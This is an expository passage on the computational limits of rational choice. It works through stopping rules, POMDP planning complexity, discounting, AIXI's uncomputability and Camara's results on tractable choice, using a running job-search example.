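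Suppose the agent must estimate the probability that certain distant digits of π are 7s, and no fast algorithm can predict those digits better than chance. If the agent kept pricing a bet that pays 1 on a 7 at 0.3, a trader could keep selling it such bets, pay out only 0.1 per bet on average, and make unlimited profits. The agent's price must therefore approach 0.1, even though each digit is a fixed mathematical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow for practical use.

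Logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about uncomputable questions. As Demski points out, if delay brings some benefit, an agent of this kind could never press the button while continuing to believe that it eventually will.

In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a related criterion for choices, which they called bounded inductive rationality. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each decision gives it a reward between 0 and 1. Before each reward arrives, the agent estimates it. A hypothesis is a fast algorithm that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward. The agent is rational in their sense if:

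1. in the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets, and
2. whenever a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent tests it infinitely often by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose in every round the agent can either take 0.4 for certain or bet that a distant digit of π is even and get 1 if it is. It can't compute the digit in time, and we assume the digits look random to it. One hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet yields 0.5 on average, so its rewards in tests won't fall further and further short of that promise. By the second condition, the agent's own estimate can then be below 0.49 in only finitely many rounds.

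The first condition then requires the agent's average reward to be at least about 0.49 in the long run, which the agent can achieve only by betting in at least 90% of rounds. A hypothesis that promises 0.499 raises this to 99%, and the same argument works for any promise below 0.5, so the agent learns to bet almost every time. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the same bet falls short by 0.4 per test on average, so the agent can reject it. But if some fast algorithm could predict the digits, a hypothesis that used it could promise a higher reward and deliver that reward, and the agent would have to learn to do as well as that hypothesis.

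This is a substantial improvement on a theory that requires the agent to already know every digit of π. But the guarantee concerns infinitely many rounds and sets no limit on how long the agent may take to learn. The theory also assumes numerical rewards. To apply it to Ines, someone would first have to combine the pay, interest and security of each job into a single number, and her difficulty is that she has no settled way to do that.

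## Finite horizons: when a computable agent must stop looking and planning

A rule that does well in the long run is of limited use to Ines, who has to take a job at some point. Suppose offers now reach her one at a time, in a series with no fixed end, from the firm, the orchestra or the school, and the same employer may make more than one offer. She needs a rule that determines both when she stops looking and which job she takes.

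### Why every rule that always stops has a common horizon

In the June 2026 version of *Decisions over Sequences*, Bhardwaj and Chatterjee define a decision rule as anything that assigns a decision to every endless sequence of options from a finite set. A rule is a stopping rule if, on every sequence, it decides after finitely many options, a number that may vary by sequence, and nothing later can change the decision. A stopping rule is bounded if it has a common horizon, a single number of options that is enough for every sequence. For example, if Ines takes the best of the first 10 offers when the orchestra writes first and the best of the first 20 otherwise, her horizon is 20.

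A common horizon looks like a much stricter requirement. It seems that a rule could always stop and yet take a week on one sequence, a year on another, and so on without limit. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove that no such rule exists. Suppose Ines had one:

1. However large a number we name, some sequence would keep her looking for longer than that. We could therefore collect infinitely many sequences, each of which keeps her looking longer than the one before.
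2. Each of these begins with one of only three offers, so infinitely many begin with the same offer. Keep those and discard the rest.
3. Infinitely many of the sequences that remain also agree on the second offer. Keep those, and continue in the same way with the third offer, the fourth and so on.
4. The shared offers, taken in order, form a new endless sequence. However far we follow it, infinitely many of the collected sequences match it up to that point.
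5. Ines always stops, so she decides on the new sequence after some number of offers, say 50. She must then decide within 50 offers on every collected sequence that starts the same way, and there are infinitely many of those. But each collected sequence keeps her looking longer than the last, so at most 50 of them can end that early.

This contradiction proves that a horizon exists, but not how long it is. If the rule is a program, a computer can find the horizon by trying every possible series of first offers and extending each until the program decides. The theorem guarantees that this search ends, but it could take a very long time, since even a short program can count to an enormous number before deciding.

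No algorithm can determine in general whether a program is a stopping rule. For example, a program might run another program M, reading one offer for each step of M, and take the first offer when M halts. The first program is a stopping rule if and only if M halts.

### Turing machines, automata and continuity

Bhardwaj and Chatterjee call a decision rule computable if some Turing machine reads the sequence from its tape and halts with the right decision on every sequence. A machine that halts has read only finitely many options, so every computable rule is a stopping rule and has a common horizon. A finite automaton can therefore carry out the rule, with one state for each series of offers that Ines might have seen so far. Since a Turing machine can do anything an automaton can, the computable rules are exactly those a finite automaton can carry out.

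An unlimited memory therefore gives an agent no extra power here, but the finite memory it needs may be huge. With three possible offers and a horizon of 10, this construction uses 88,572 states besides the starting one. With a horizon of 100, it uses about 8 × 10^47. Many rules need far fewer states. If Ines waits up to 100 offers for the orchestra and otherwise takes the best job she has seen, she only has to remember how many offers have come and whether the firm was among them, which takes about 200 states.

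The equivalence fails when lists are finite but can be any length. Suppose a rule must answer "yes" if a list consists of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, and "no" otherwise. A Turing machine can count the letters on its tape, but a finite automaton has too few states to do this for every list, just as it had too few to compare salaries of any size. A rule can read a finite list to its end, however long the list is, whereas a rule for endless sequences has to set its own stopping point.

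Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove that the computable choice rules, which always pick something that appears in the sequence, are exactly the continuous ones, which can be defined without mentioning machines. Two sequences count as close if they agree for a long initial stretch, and a choice rule is continuous if, for every sequence, all sequences close enough to it lead to the same choice. The result is plausible because continuity here is nearly the definition of a stopping rule. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee also point out that the common horizon follows from a standard fact of topology. The space of all sequences from a finite set is compact, and for a continuous function on a compact space, a single standard of "close enough" works everywhere.

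### The best option may never come

Suppose Ines ranks the orchestra first, the firm second and the school last, and wants the best job that ever appears in the sequence. If the orchestra offers her a job, she can accept at once. But if only the firm makes offers, she can't settle for it after 10 weeks or 10,000, because the orchestra might make an offer the week after. Her search never ends, so no Turing machine can carry out this rule. The rule is also discontinuous, because a sequence of offers only from the firm is very close to one in which the orchestra makes its first offer in week 10,001, yet the best job is different.

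Bhardwaj and Chatterjee conclude that rationality, in the sense of maximising a preference ordering, is incompatible with computability, and compare this with Kramer's result about automata. The conclusion is correct for their definition, but the difficulty comes from the rule rather than the ordering, which contains only three jobs. The rule requires choosing the best item in an endless sequence, however long the wait. Someone who would rather work for the firm now than for the orchestra in 200 years doesn't want to follow that rule.

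Every computable choice rule has a bad worst case. If Ines's horizon is 100 and the first 100 offers all come from the school, she ends up at the school even if the next offer comes from the orchestra. With a longer horizon, the same thing happens after a longer run of school offers. How much this matters depends on how likely such a run is.

### Two rules with a horizon

Suppose Ines lets her friends decide between the firm and the orchestra. They make recommendations one at a time, and she takes the first job that gets two. One job must have two by the third recommendation, so the horizon is 3. The following automaton carries out her rule.

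| What Ines remembers | Next friend says "firm" | Next friend says "orchestra" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Firm once | Orchestra once |
| Firm once | Takes the firm | Each once |
| Orchestra once | Each once | Takes the orchestra |
| Each once | Takes the firm | Takes the orchestra |

Apart from the starting state, the automaton has five states, three for what she remembers and two for her decisions. The general construction would use 14, because it also records the order of the recommendations.

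In the general version of this rule, each mention of an option adds that option's weight to its total, and the agent takes the first option whose total reaches a threshold. With three jobs, a weight of 1 each and a threshold of 3, the search lasts at most seven recommendations, since six could leave every job with two.

An observer who doesn't know the weights can still test for the rule. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove that a computable choice rule is of this kind if and only if it satisfies two conditions:

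1. If Ines chooses the firm from a sequence, she still chooses it when one of its mentions moves a place earlier, or when a mention of another job drops out.
2. Take a series of mentions just long enough to make her choose the firm, and cut it short. Then add a series that never mentions the firm and would be enough by itself to make her choose another job. She must not choose the firm from the result.

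Their second rule is satisficing with limited attention. The agent has a ranking, a threshold option and a number *k*. She takes the first option that is at least as good as the threshold, but if none of the first *k* qualifies, she takes the best of those *k*. Suppose Ines adds a call centre at the bottom of her ranking, makes the firm her threshold, and looks at no more than two offers. If offers come from the school, the call centre and the orchestra, in that order, she takes the school. If her threshold were the call centre, she would take the first offer, whatever it was. If it were the orchestra, she would take the better of the first two.

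Three conditions on the agent's non-decisive options identify this rule. An option is decisive if she always takes it when it comes up before she has stopped. Her choices among the non-decisive options must satisfy a version of contraction consistency, and her choices between pairs of them must not form a cycle. Replacing one of them with another must also leave the length of her search unchanged. An agent breaks this last condition if she takes the third offer when it comes from the firm or the orchestra and otherwise waits for the fifth.

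Because of the common horizon, finitely many initial stretches determine everything the agent will do, so such conditions can in principle be tested. But with three options and a horizon of 10, there could be 59,049 stretches to test.

### Where the common horizon fails

The proof needs a finite set of options. Suppose instead that each item in the sequence can be any whole number, and a rule reads the first number *n*, inspects the next *n* items and takes the largest. The rule always stops, but there is no common horizon because *n* can be arbitrarily large. Step 2 of the proof fails because infinitely many sequences can all begin with different numbers. This exception matters little for job offers, since salaries in whole pounds below some maximum form a finite set, though the horizon may still be very long.

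The proof also assumes that every sequence is possible. If Ines knows that the orchestra will write eventually, but not when, then waiting for the orchestra is a rule that always stops but has no common horizon. The proof fails in this case because the new sequence in step 4 might be one in which the orchestra never writes, which she has ruled out.

A more serious objection is to requiring a decision on every sequence, including those that have no chance of occurring. In John McCall's 1970 model of job search, wage offers arrive independently from a known distribution, and the best policy is to accept the first wage above a certain level, called the reservation wage. If each offer has a 5% chance of being high enough, a searcher waits for 20 offers on average, and the probability that she waits forever is zero. But some sequences never contain a high enough wage, so her policy is neither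 a stopping rule nor computable in Bhardwaj and Chatterjee's sense. Yet a simple program can follow it by comparing each wage with a fixed number. "Uncomputable" here means that the program would run forever on some sequences, which is much less worrying when those sequences have probability zero.

Bhardwaj and Chatterjee defend their stricter demand by arguing that waiting may become increasingly costly, that the searcher may have little to live on while she waits, and that she may lose confidence in her picture of the market. The last reason applies in Michael Rothschild's 1974 model, where a shopper looks for a low price without knowing how prices vary. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee note that, because of this uncertainty, the best search must end after a limited number of steps.

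A simple case shows how. Suppose Ines can take the school's offer at any time. The orchestra is worth 60 more to her, and each further offer costs her 1 in time. If she knows that each offer has a 5% chance of coming from the orchestra, another look is worth 0.05 × 60 = 3, so she should continue for as long as it takes. Now suppose she thinks it equally likely that the orchestra isn't hiring at all. After *n* offers from elsewhere, the probability that it is hiring has fallen to

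0.95^*n* / (1 + 0.95^*n*).

She should continue only while 3 times this probability is more than 1. This product is about 1.02 after 13 offers and 0.98 after 14, so her uncertainty leads her to give up after the fourteenth, without her having to impose a horizon.

### What a cutoff costs

When the odds are known and favourable, an agent may lose very little by imposing an artificial cutoff. If each offer has an independent 5% chance of coming from the orchestra, the probability that none of the first *n* offers does is 0.95^*n*.

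| Offers before the cutoff | Chance of missing the orchestra |
|---|---|
| 20 | 35.8% |
| 50 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 0.004% |

With a cutoff at 100, Ines misses the orchestra about once in 170 searches. If the orchestra is worth 60 more to her than her alternative, she loses an average of about 0.36 per search, before counting the time she saves.

The right cutoff depends on the chance per offer. If that chance were 0.1%, she would miss the orchestra about 90% of the time with 100 offers, and would need 4,603 to bring the risk below 1%. The calculation also assumes that the offers are independent. If the orchestra has frozen its hiring for the year, she learns little more from a hundred offers than from ten, and the table makes the cutoff look safer than it is. The calculation therefore addresses the worst case above only for someone with reasonable grounds for the probabilities.

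### Planning when the situation is partly hidden

Planning is harder than looking through offers because an agent's actions affect its later situation, while looking at an offer doesn't change which offers come next. The standard model of planning is a Markov decision process, in which the situation is always one of a finite number of states. Each action yields a reward and leads to the next state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action.

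If the agent can see which state it is in, it can plan by backward induction, finding the best action in every state at the last step and then working backwards. With 100 states, 3 actions and 50 steps, this takes about 1.5 million small calculations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) note in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that such problems can be solved in polynomial time with a finite horizon, and also with an endless one if the agent discounts later costs or minimises its average cost. An endless horizon therefore does not by itself make planning intractable.

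Planning gets much harder when the agent can't see the state. Suppose the orchestra's conductor has already formed an opinion of Ines that she can't observe, and each week Ines gets either an encouraging or a discouraging hint. A ten-week plan must specify an action for the first week, for each of two possible situations in the second week, for each of four in the third, and so on, for a total of 1,023 situations. With three actions available each week, there are 3^1,023 plans, or about 10^488.

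A good algorithm needn't examine every plan, but it probably can't avoid exponential time in the worst case. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with partly hidden states over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems, including all those in NP, that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any of them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a proof that deciding whether any plan's expected value exceeds a given threshold remains this hard even if, as with the conductor's opinion, nothing the agent does can change the hidden state and its only difficulty is deciding what to find out and how to use it.

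Settling for a nearly optimal answer makes the knapsack problem tractable, but it doesn't help in general with planning of this kind. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of planning with hidden states, polynomial-time algorithms can't, or very probably can't, guarantee a plan within a fixed factor or a fixed amount of the best. These are worst-case results, so Ines's problem might still be easy.

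### Planning without a last step

Planners often can't say in advance how many steps they need. *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* gives this as the usual reason for working with an infinite horizon. But when states are hidden, removing the limit on steps can turn a very hard problem into an impossible one. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine the answer.

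The proof uses probabilistic automata, which read a string of symbols and move between states partly at random. No algorithm can always tell whether there is a string that such an automaton accepts with a probability above a given threshold. If an agent learns nothing useful while acting, its plan is just a string of actions, so an algorithm that could settle the planning question could also settle the one about strings. Madani and colleagues obtained the same result for agents that maximise discounted, undiscounted or average reward.

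With discounting, an algorithm can calculate the best achievable total to any precision. It can fail to decide whether that total reaches the threshold only when the two are exactly equal. Ines can avoid this problem by accepting a small error, as she can with two jobs of equal utility. Without discounting, even approximation can be impossible. The results about approximation in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) cover only undiscounted objectives.

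Limiting an agent to finite memory doesn't remove the obstacle if the memory can be any size. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) explains that the question about thresholds remains undecidable, and so does the question of whether an agent can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If memory is tightly limited, the question about reaching a goal becomes NP-complete, which is hard but computable, according to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024). A bound on memory can therefore make some undecidable questions computable, as a bound on time can.

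### Discounting as a horizon

Suppose an agent multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99 for every step it has to wait, and no reward is larger than 1. The greatest possible total is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Everything after the first *n* steps can add at most 100 × 0.99^*n*, which is 0.99^*n* of the greatest possible total of 100. This share falls below 1% at 459 steps. An agent whose preferences have no last step can therefore find the best plan for the first 459 steps, ignore the rest, and lose less than 1% of that total.

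| Discount factor per step | Steps until the rest is under 1% of the greatest total |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 |

The same reasoning applies to waiting for an offer. The 5% calculation limited Ines's average loss and depended on the odds. If she discounts by 1% a week, a cutoff at 459 weeks limits her loss on every sequence, whatever the odds. Discounting would also make the button example computable, because a press in the distant future would hardly count.

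A finite horizon makes the calculation possible, but not quick. If the agent has two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about 10^276 histories of 459 steps.

Discounting also changes what the agent is trying to achieve. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* argues that neither a discount nor a last step has a reasonable interpretation for an agent that runs for a very long time, and it studies the average reward per step instead. The objection is convincing where the steps are short. A program that controls a power station and discounts by 1% a minute gives an accident in 24 hours about one two-millionth of the weight of an accident now. A designer can choose a factor closer to 1, but the horizon then lengthens, as the table shows. If impatience is already part of the objective function, the cutoff requires no further change to the objective.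 If the designer adds it only to make planning manageable, the agent may neglect things the designer cares about.

### AIXI, an ideal agent that cannot be computed

All these planners have a model of their environment, but Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI starts without one. It considers every environment that a very broad class of programs can describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights as it observes what happens. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all these environments.

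Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable, whether it discounts or has a finite lifetime:

1. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's action after any history.
2. Another program could then act as a hostile environment. It would pay nothing as long as the agent did what AIXI would do. After the first departure, it would pay 1 at every step.
3. In this environment, AIXI would get nothing. It would learn to predict this, so the future reward it expected from carrying on would fall towards zero.
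4. But AIXI gave the hostile environment some positive weight at the start, say one in a million, and no observation counts against it. Departing from its usual action is therefore worth at least a millionth of the greatest possible reward. Once AIXI expected less than that from carrying on, it would depart, which contradicts the assumption that it does what AIXI does.

For any fixed lifetime, a finite table could store the best plan, but no single program can produce the right table for every lifetime.

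Leike and Hutter then ask how far AIXI is from being computable. They propose that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, meaning that some program makes a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody may know when it has. The halting problem is limit computable, because a program can guess that M runs forever and change its guess if M halts.

The original form of AIXI with an endless horizon is not even limit computable, for two reasons. Two actions may tie, and ties are hard to confirm. The original definition also counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues with no further reward. AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter remove both problems by counting every reward the agent receives and by accepting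 any action within a small margin of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable even with an endless horizon.

Discounting helps more when the agent knows its environment. If the environment is computable and certain to continue, and the discount factors are computable, then a nearly optimal agent is computable too. Leike and Hutter obtain one by cutting off the calculation where the remaining rewards are too small to matter. The improved AIXI therefore remains uncomputable because it has to learn about its environment, which requires weighing programs without knowing which will ever produce another observation.

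Later work has addressed another limitation of AIXI, which can't properly reason about a world that contains agents like itself because it is not among the environments it considers. Reflective AIXI gets round this with a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses this framework for several agents that learn about one another. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so reflective AIXI has an anytime algorithm, one that can give a provisional answer whenever someone stops it. That is a better result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. But such an algorithm gives no indication of how good its current answer is, so an agent with a deadline might have to act on a guess that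 more computing time would have reversed.

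## Whether fast choice can satisfy the expected-utility axioms and still do well

An agent with a deadline may have to give up on the best option, even if an algorithm could eventually find it. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara argues that for many objectives, such an agent would be mistaken to try to stay consistent by choosing as if it were maximising the expected value of some simpler utility function. A fast agent that satisfies the expected-utility axioms can end up with almost none of the available value, while a simple rule that breaks them guarantees at least half.

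### Many decisions at once

Suppose Ines goes freelance and has to agree terms with 100 clients. Each client offers her two contracts, and her choice with one client doesn't restrict her choices with the others. What a contract pays depends on events that may also affect the other contracts, so the payments can rise and fall together. Camara calls this kind of menu a product menu. A list of the 200 contracts describes the menu completely, but a plan picks one contract from each client, so there are 2^100 plans, too many to examine one by one.

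A plan is a list *X* = (*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ), where *X*ᵢ gives the outcome of decision *i* in each state of the world, as a number from 0 to 1. A utility function *u* applies to the whole list of outcomes, so it can depend on how they combine. In Camara's model, an agent satisfies the expected-utility axioms if there is one continuous *u* such that, from every menu, the agent chooses a plan with the highest expected value of *u*. The menus include every product menu and every pair of plans. An observer who knew all the agent's choices from pairs could work out *u* except for its zero point and unit.

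The agent must also be tractable, choosing in polynomial time across all these menus, since it could simply memorise the answers to a few.

### When each decision must stand alone

Camara's first theorem concerns symmetric agents, who don't care which decision a payment comes from. This is plausible for money. If P ≠ NP, the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm solves NP-hard problems, then a symmetric agent can be tractable and satisfy the axioms only if its utility function is additively separable:

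*u*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ).

On a product menu, such an agent can take the best option in each decision without considering the other decisions. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing, and many people seem to do it. In the experiments reported in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2023), 40–43% of subjects made choices consistent with it. Conversely, if *u* is separable and quick to calculate, choosing from product menus is tractable.

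The proof shows that an agent with any other symmetric utility function could solve an NP-hard problem. In one such problem, MAX 2-SAT, someone has a list of requests about yes-or-no questions, each of which is satisfied if at least one of two answers comes out as requested. The task is to satisfy as many requests as possible. An agent whose utility is the largest single payment it receives could solve the problem as follows:

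1. Create one state for each request, all equally likely.
2. Turn each question into a decision between a "yes" option and a "no" option. Each option pays 1 in the states whose requests it satisfies and 0 in the rest.
3. A state is then worth 1 to the agent if its request is satisfied, and 0 if not.
4. The expected utility of a plan is therefore the share of requests it satisfies, so the agent's best plan solves MAX 2-SAT.

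For other utility functions, Camara adjusts the payments, and sometimes starts from the opposite problem of satisfying as few requests as possible.

If Ines cares only about her total income, her utility function is separable only if it is a straight line, which would make her neutral towards risk. Suppose she can choose between two coin tosses. In the first, two clients both pay her 1 on heads and neither pays on tails. In the second, one client pays her 1 on heads and the other pays her 1 on tails. A separable agent is indifferent, because each client pays half the time either way. If Ines is symmetric and strictly prefers the second toss, then by the theorem she can't both satisfy the axioms on every menu and choose quickly (assuming P ≠ NP).

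### When some decisions interact

Agents that aren't symmetric have more freedom. Suppose Ines must choose one of three cities to live in and also make 20 yes-or-no purchases, such as a winter coat and sunscreen. How much she values each purchase depends on the city, but not on the other purchases. She can work out the best purchases for each city separately and then compare the cities. This takes about 120 small evaluations, instead of a comparison of more than three million complete plans. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing.

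To measure how much the decisions interact, Camara draws a network with a point for each decision. Two points are linked unless the utility function is the sum of one part that ignores the first decision and another that ignores the second. The network's Hadwiger number is the largest number of points, all linked to each other, that can be left after deleting points or merging linked ones.

| How *n* decisions interact | Hadwiger number |
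|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 |
| One decision, such as the city, interacts with all the others | 2 |
| Decisions interact only within separate groups of *k* | *k* |
| Every decision interacts with every other | *n* |

Under the second theorem, tractable choice can satisfy the axioms only if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. The agent may use a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the menu's description. The theorem therefore assumes a stronger conjecture, the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, which is that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, in less than exponential time, even with such hints. A symmetric utility function links either every pair of decisions or none, so for symmetric agents the condition again requires separability.

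Camara also states a converse, that choice from product menus is tractable if the utility function has so few interactions and is quick to calculate. This appears to be too strong. Suppose the decisions form a square grid and each interacts only with its immediate neighbours. However large the grid, its Hadwiger number is at most 4, as it is for any network that can be drawn on a page without crossing links. But Francisco Barahona showed in 1982 that finding the lowest-energy state of a flat grid of tiny magnets in an outside field is NP-hard, and a product menu can encode that problem, with each magnet as a decision between two options. Having so few interactions is therefore necessary for tractability but doesn't seem to be enough. The conflict between the axioms and good performance relies only on the condition being necessary.

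### A hundred contracts

Suppose Ines has 100 clients and wants to maximise the expected square root of her total income. There are 102 equally likely states. With client *i*, contract G pays 1 in state *i* and nothing otherwise. With every client, contract B pays 1 in each of the last two states.

If Ines treats each client separately, she sees a 2/102 chance of being paid under B and a 1/102 chance under G, so she takes B every time. She then earns 100 in two states and nothing in the other 100. If she takes G every time instead, she earns 1 in each of 100 states.

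| Plan | Calculation | Expected square root of income |
|---|---|---|
| B throughout | 2/102 × √100 | 0.196 |
| G throughout | 100/102 × √1 | 0.980 |
| B once, then G | 101/102 × √1 | 0.990 |

The last plan is the best available. Treating the clients separately gets her only about 20% of its value, and would get her only about 2% with 10,000 clients and 10,002 states.

A separable agent can't avoid this problem by preferring smaller payments. It would then choose G here, but Camara could replace B with a contract that never pays, and the agent would choose that. Taking a few interactions into account doesn't help either. If the network has few links, it contains a large set of decisions with no links among them, and Camara can create the same problem with those decisions.

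To state the general result, Camara measures a choice rule by the fraction of the best expected payoff that it guarantees on every product menu. The agent's true objective must give 0 when nothing pays, and never less. If NP ⊄ P/poly (the conjecture that NP-hard problems stay intractable even with polynomial hints), there are objectives for which:

1. every tractable rule that satisfies the axioms guarantees a fraction that shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows, and
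2. some tractable rule that breaks the axioms guarantees at least half.

The square root of total income is one such objective. The result covers any symmetric objective that rises whenever any payment rises, has diminishing returns, is quick to calculate, and grows more slowly than *n* raised to some power below 1 when all *n* decisions pay 1.

For these objectives, an agent therefore can't choose quickly, satisfy the axioms and do well all at once. With unlimited time, it can satisfy the axioms and maximise its objective. With limited time, it can either satisfy the axioms by ignoring most interactions or guarantee itself a decent share of the best payoff.

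### The greedy rule

The rule that guarantees half makes the decisions in a fixed order. For each one, it picks the option that adds most to the expected objective given the choices already made, as if later decisions would add nothing.

For the first client in the example, contract B adds 2/102 and G adds 1/102, so the rule selects B. For the second client, another B would add only 0.83/102, because it would raise the square root in two states from 1 to about 1.414. G would still add 1/102, so the rule selects G from then on and reaches 0.990.

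The guarantee follows from comparing each greedy choice with the choice that the best plan would make. Suppose the rule has made some of its choices and a perfect planner could complete the rest. The rule's next choice may lower the total payoff that the planner can still reach, because it replaces the option the planner would have chosen. But that option would add no more at that moment than the greedy option does, and because of diminishing returns it would add even less on top of the planner's later choices. Each greedy choice therefore lowers the reachable payoff by at most the amount it adds to the rule's own payoff. Over all decisions, the rule falls short of the best payoff by at most its own total payoff, so it gets at least half of the best payoff.

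The greedy rule can get barely more than half of the best plan's expected value. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and only the largest payment in each state counts. In the first decision, Ines can have 1 in state one or 0.99 in state two. In the second, she can have 1 in state one or nothing. The greedy rule takes the 1 first, after which the second decision can't add anything, so its expected value is 0.5. The best plan takes 0.99 in state two and then 1 in state one, for an expected value of 0.995. This plan does as well as the greedy one in state one and better in state two, so the greedy rule can choose a plan that is dominated under the agent's own objective while still keeping its guarantee. If Ines had taken the decisions in the opposite order, the rule would have found the best plan.

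### What the choices do not reveal

Throughout the example, Ines has a complete ranking of every plan, given by the expected square root of her income. The result therefore does not support the idea that good choosers have gaps in their preferences. But no continuous utility function reproduces her choices, so an observer cannot infer what she wants by fitting one to them.

The greedy rule itself violates only one of the axioms, continuity. Apart from some ties, it ranks plans as a dictionary orders words. It compares the expected objective from the first decision alone, then from the first two together if the first is equal, and so on. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence. It violates continuity because it ranks a payment from the second client above no payment, yet ranks any chance of a payment from the first client, however small, above a guaranteed payment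 from the second.

An agent that followed the dictionary ranking everywhere would do very badly when choosing between whole plans. It would give up certain payments from 99 clients for a one-in-a-million chance of a payment from the first. The guarantee of half avoids this problem because it covers only product menus, where Ines never has to give up one client's contract to get another's. If she were offered only two plans, she could easily calculate the expected objective of each and take the better one. But her choices would then violate more than continuity. Whenever the greedy rule missed the best plan on a product menu, she would choose the best plan over the greedy one when offered only those two, but choose the greedy one from the full menu. No ordering that ranks one of these plans strictly above the other allows both choices.

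Camara also describes a better rule that breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference on product menus themselves. It runs both the greedy rule and some tractable rule that satisfies the axioms, such as treating each decision separately, and takes the plan with the higher expected objective. Suppose again that only the largest payment in each state counts, and that there are eight equally likely states and three decisions, the first with only one option.

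| Decision | Option | States in which it pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | P | 5, 6 |
| 2 | Q | 1, 2, 8 |
| 3 | R | 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | S | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

If S isn't available, the separate chooser takes Q, because it pays in more states than P, and then R. Together with A, these cover all eight states. The greedy rule takes P, because P adds two new states and Q adds only one, and it ends up covering seven. The combined rule takes Q and R. When S is available, the separate chooser takes it instead of R and covers only five states, while the greedy rule still takes P and R. The combined rule now also takes P and R, so adding S, which it rejects, changes its second choice from Q to P.

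This rule never does worse on a product menu than the consistent rule it includes, and it still guarantees half of the best payoff. It breaches the weak axiom because it compares two imperfect plans and takes the better one, which is hard to call irrational. Randomising can also help. When only the largest payment counts, Camara gives a tractable rule that picks options at random, with calculated probabilities, and guarantees 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best payoff.

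### How much depends on unusual menus

The trap of the hundred contracts works because all the B contracts pay in the same two states. If every contract paid independently with the same probabilities as before, taking B throughout would be the best plan, yielding about 1.25 compared with 0.76 for G throughout. A separable agent is in danger of this kind of trap only where payments are strongly correlated and she has reason to spread her risks. But Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker proved in 2009 that, even when payments are independent, choosing separately will sometimes lead to a stochastically dominated plan unless the agent's aversion to risk is the same at every level of wealth.

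The theorems also depend on the hardest menus. An algorithm might find the best plan within a minute on 99% of menus but need a year on the rest. A sensible agent would stop it after a minute and accept a worse plan on those menus. In *Tractable Choice*, a short 2023 essay, Camara replies that such an agent is tractable but violates the axioms, because they require the best choice every time. On this view, people who dislike worst-case analysis should relax the definition of rationality rather than the definition of tractability.

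That reply is correct about what the theorems require, but it also means they matter less in practice. None of them rules out a fast agent that both satisfies the axioms and does well on nearly every menu it meets. How common hard menus are is an empirical question. Small menus are not hard, since with ten clients Ines could examine all 1,024 plans.

Measuring a rule by the fraction of the best payoff it achieves raises a separate problem, because adding a constant to the utility function changes that fraction without changing the preferences the function represents. If every outcome in the example were worth 1 more, choosing B throughout would yield 1.196 and the best plan 1.990, so the separable agent would get 60% of the best payoff instead of 20%. The combined rule partly answers this objection. For any tractable rule that satisfies the axioms, some tractable rule that breaks them is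 at least as good on every product menu and strictly better on some, and adding a constant doesn't change that comparison.

Nobody has proved any of the three conjectures. The weakest is P ≠ NP, which 88% of theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed. The other two each imply P ≠ NP, but they could be false even if it is true. If the second were false, part of a larger hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which most experts would find very surprising. Camara doesn't know whether the results themselves need the stronger conjectures or whether only the current proofs do. The paper is unpublished, but Camara's web page lists it as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

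### Two results about shoppers

In 2011, Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about a consumer who buys bundles of goods within a budget. They called a utility function tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best affordable bundle, and showed that if any utility function fits a finite record of purchases, a tractable one does too. Assuming tractability therefore adds nothing that an observer could test from the consumer's purchases.

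The two results are compatible because they concern different evidence. Echenique and colleagues ask what a finite list of purchases of known bundles can rule out, while Camara considers an agent's choices from all menus of lotteries. Choices between lotteries reveal much more about how an agent values combinations, which is why one strict preference between two coin tosses could show that a symmetric agent isn't separable.

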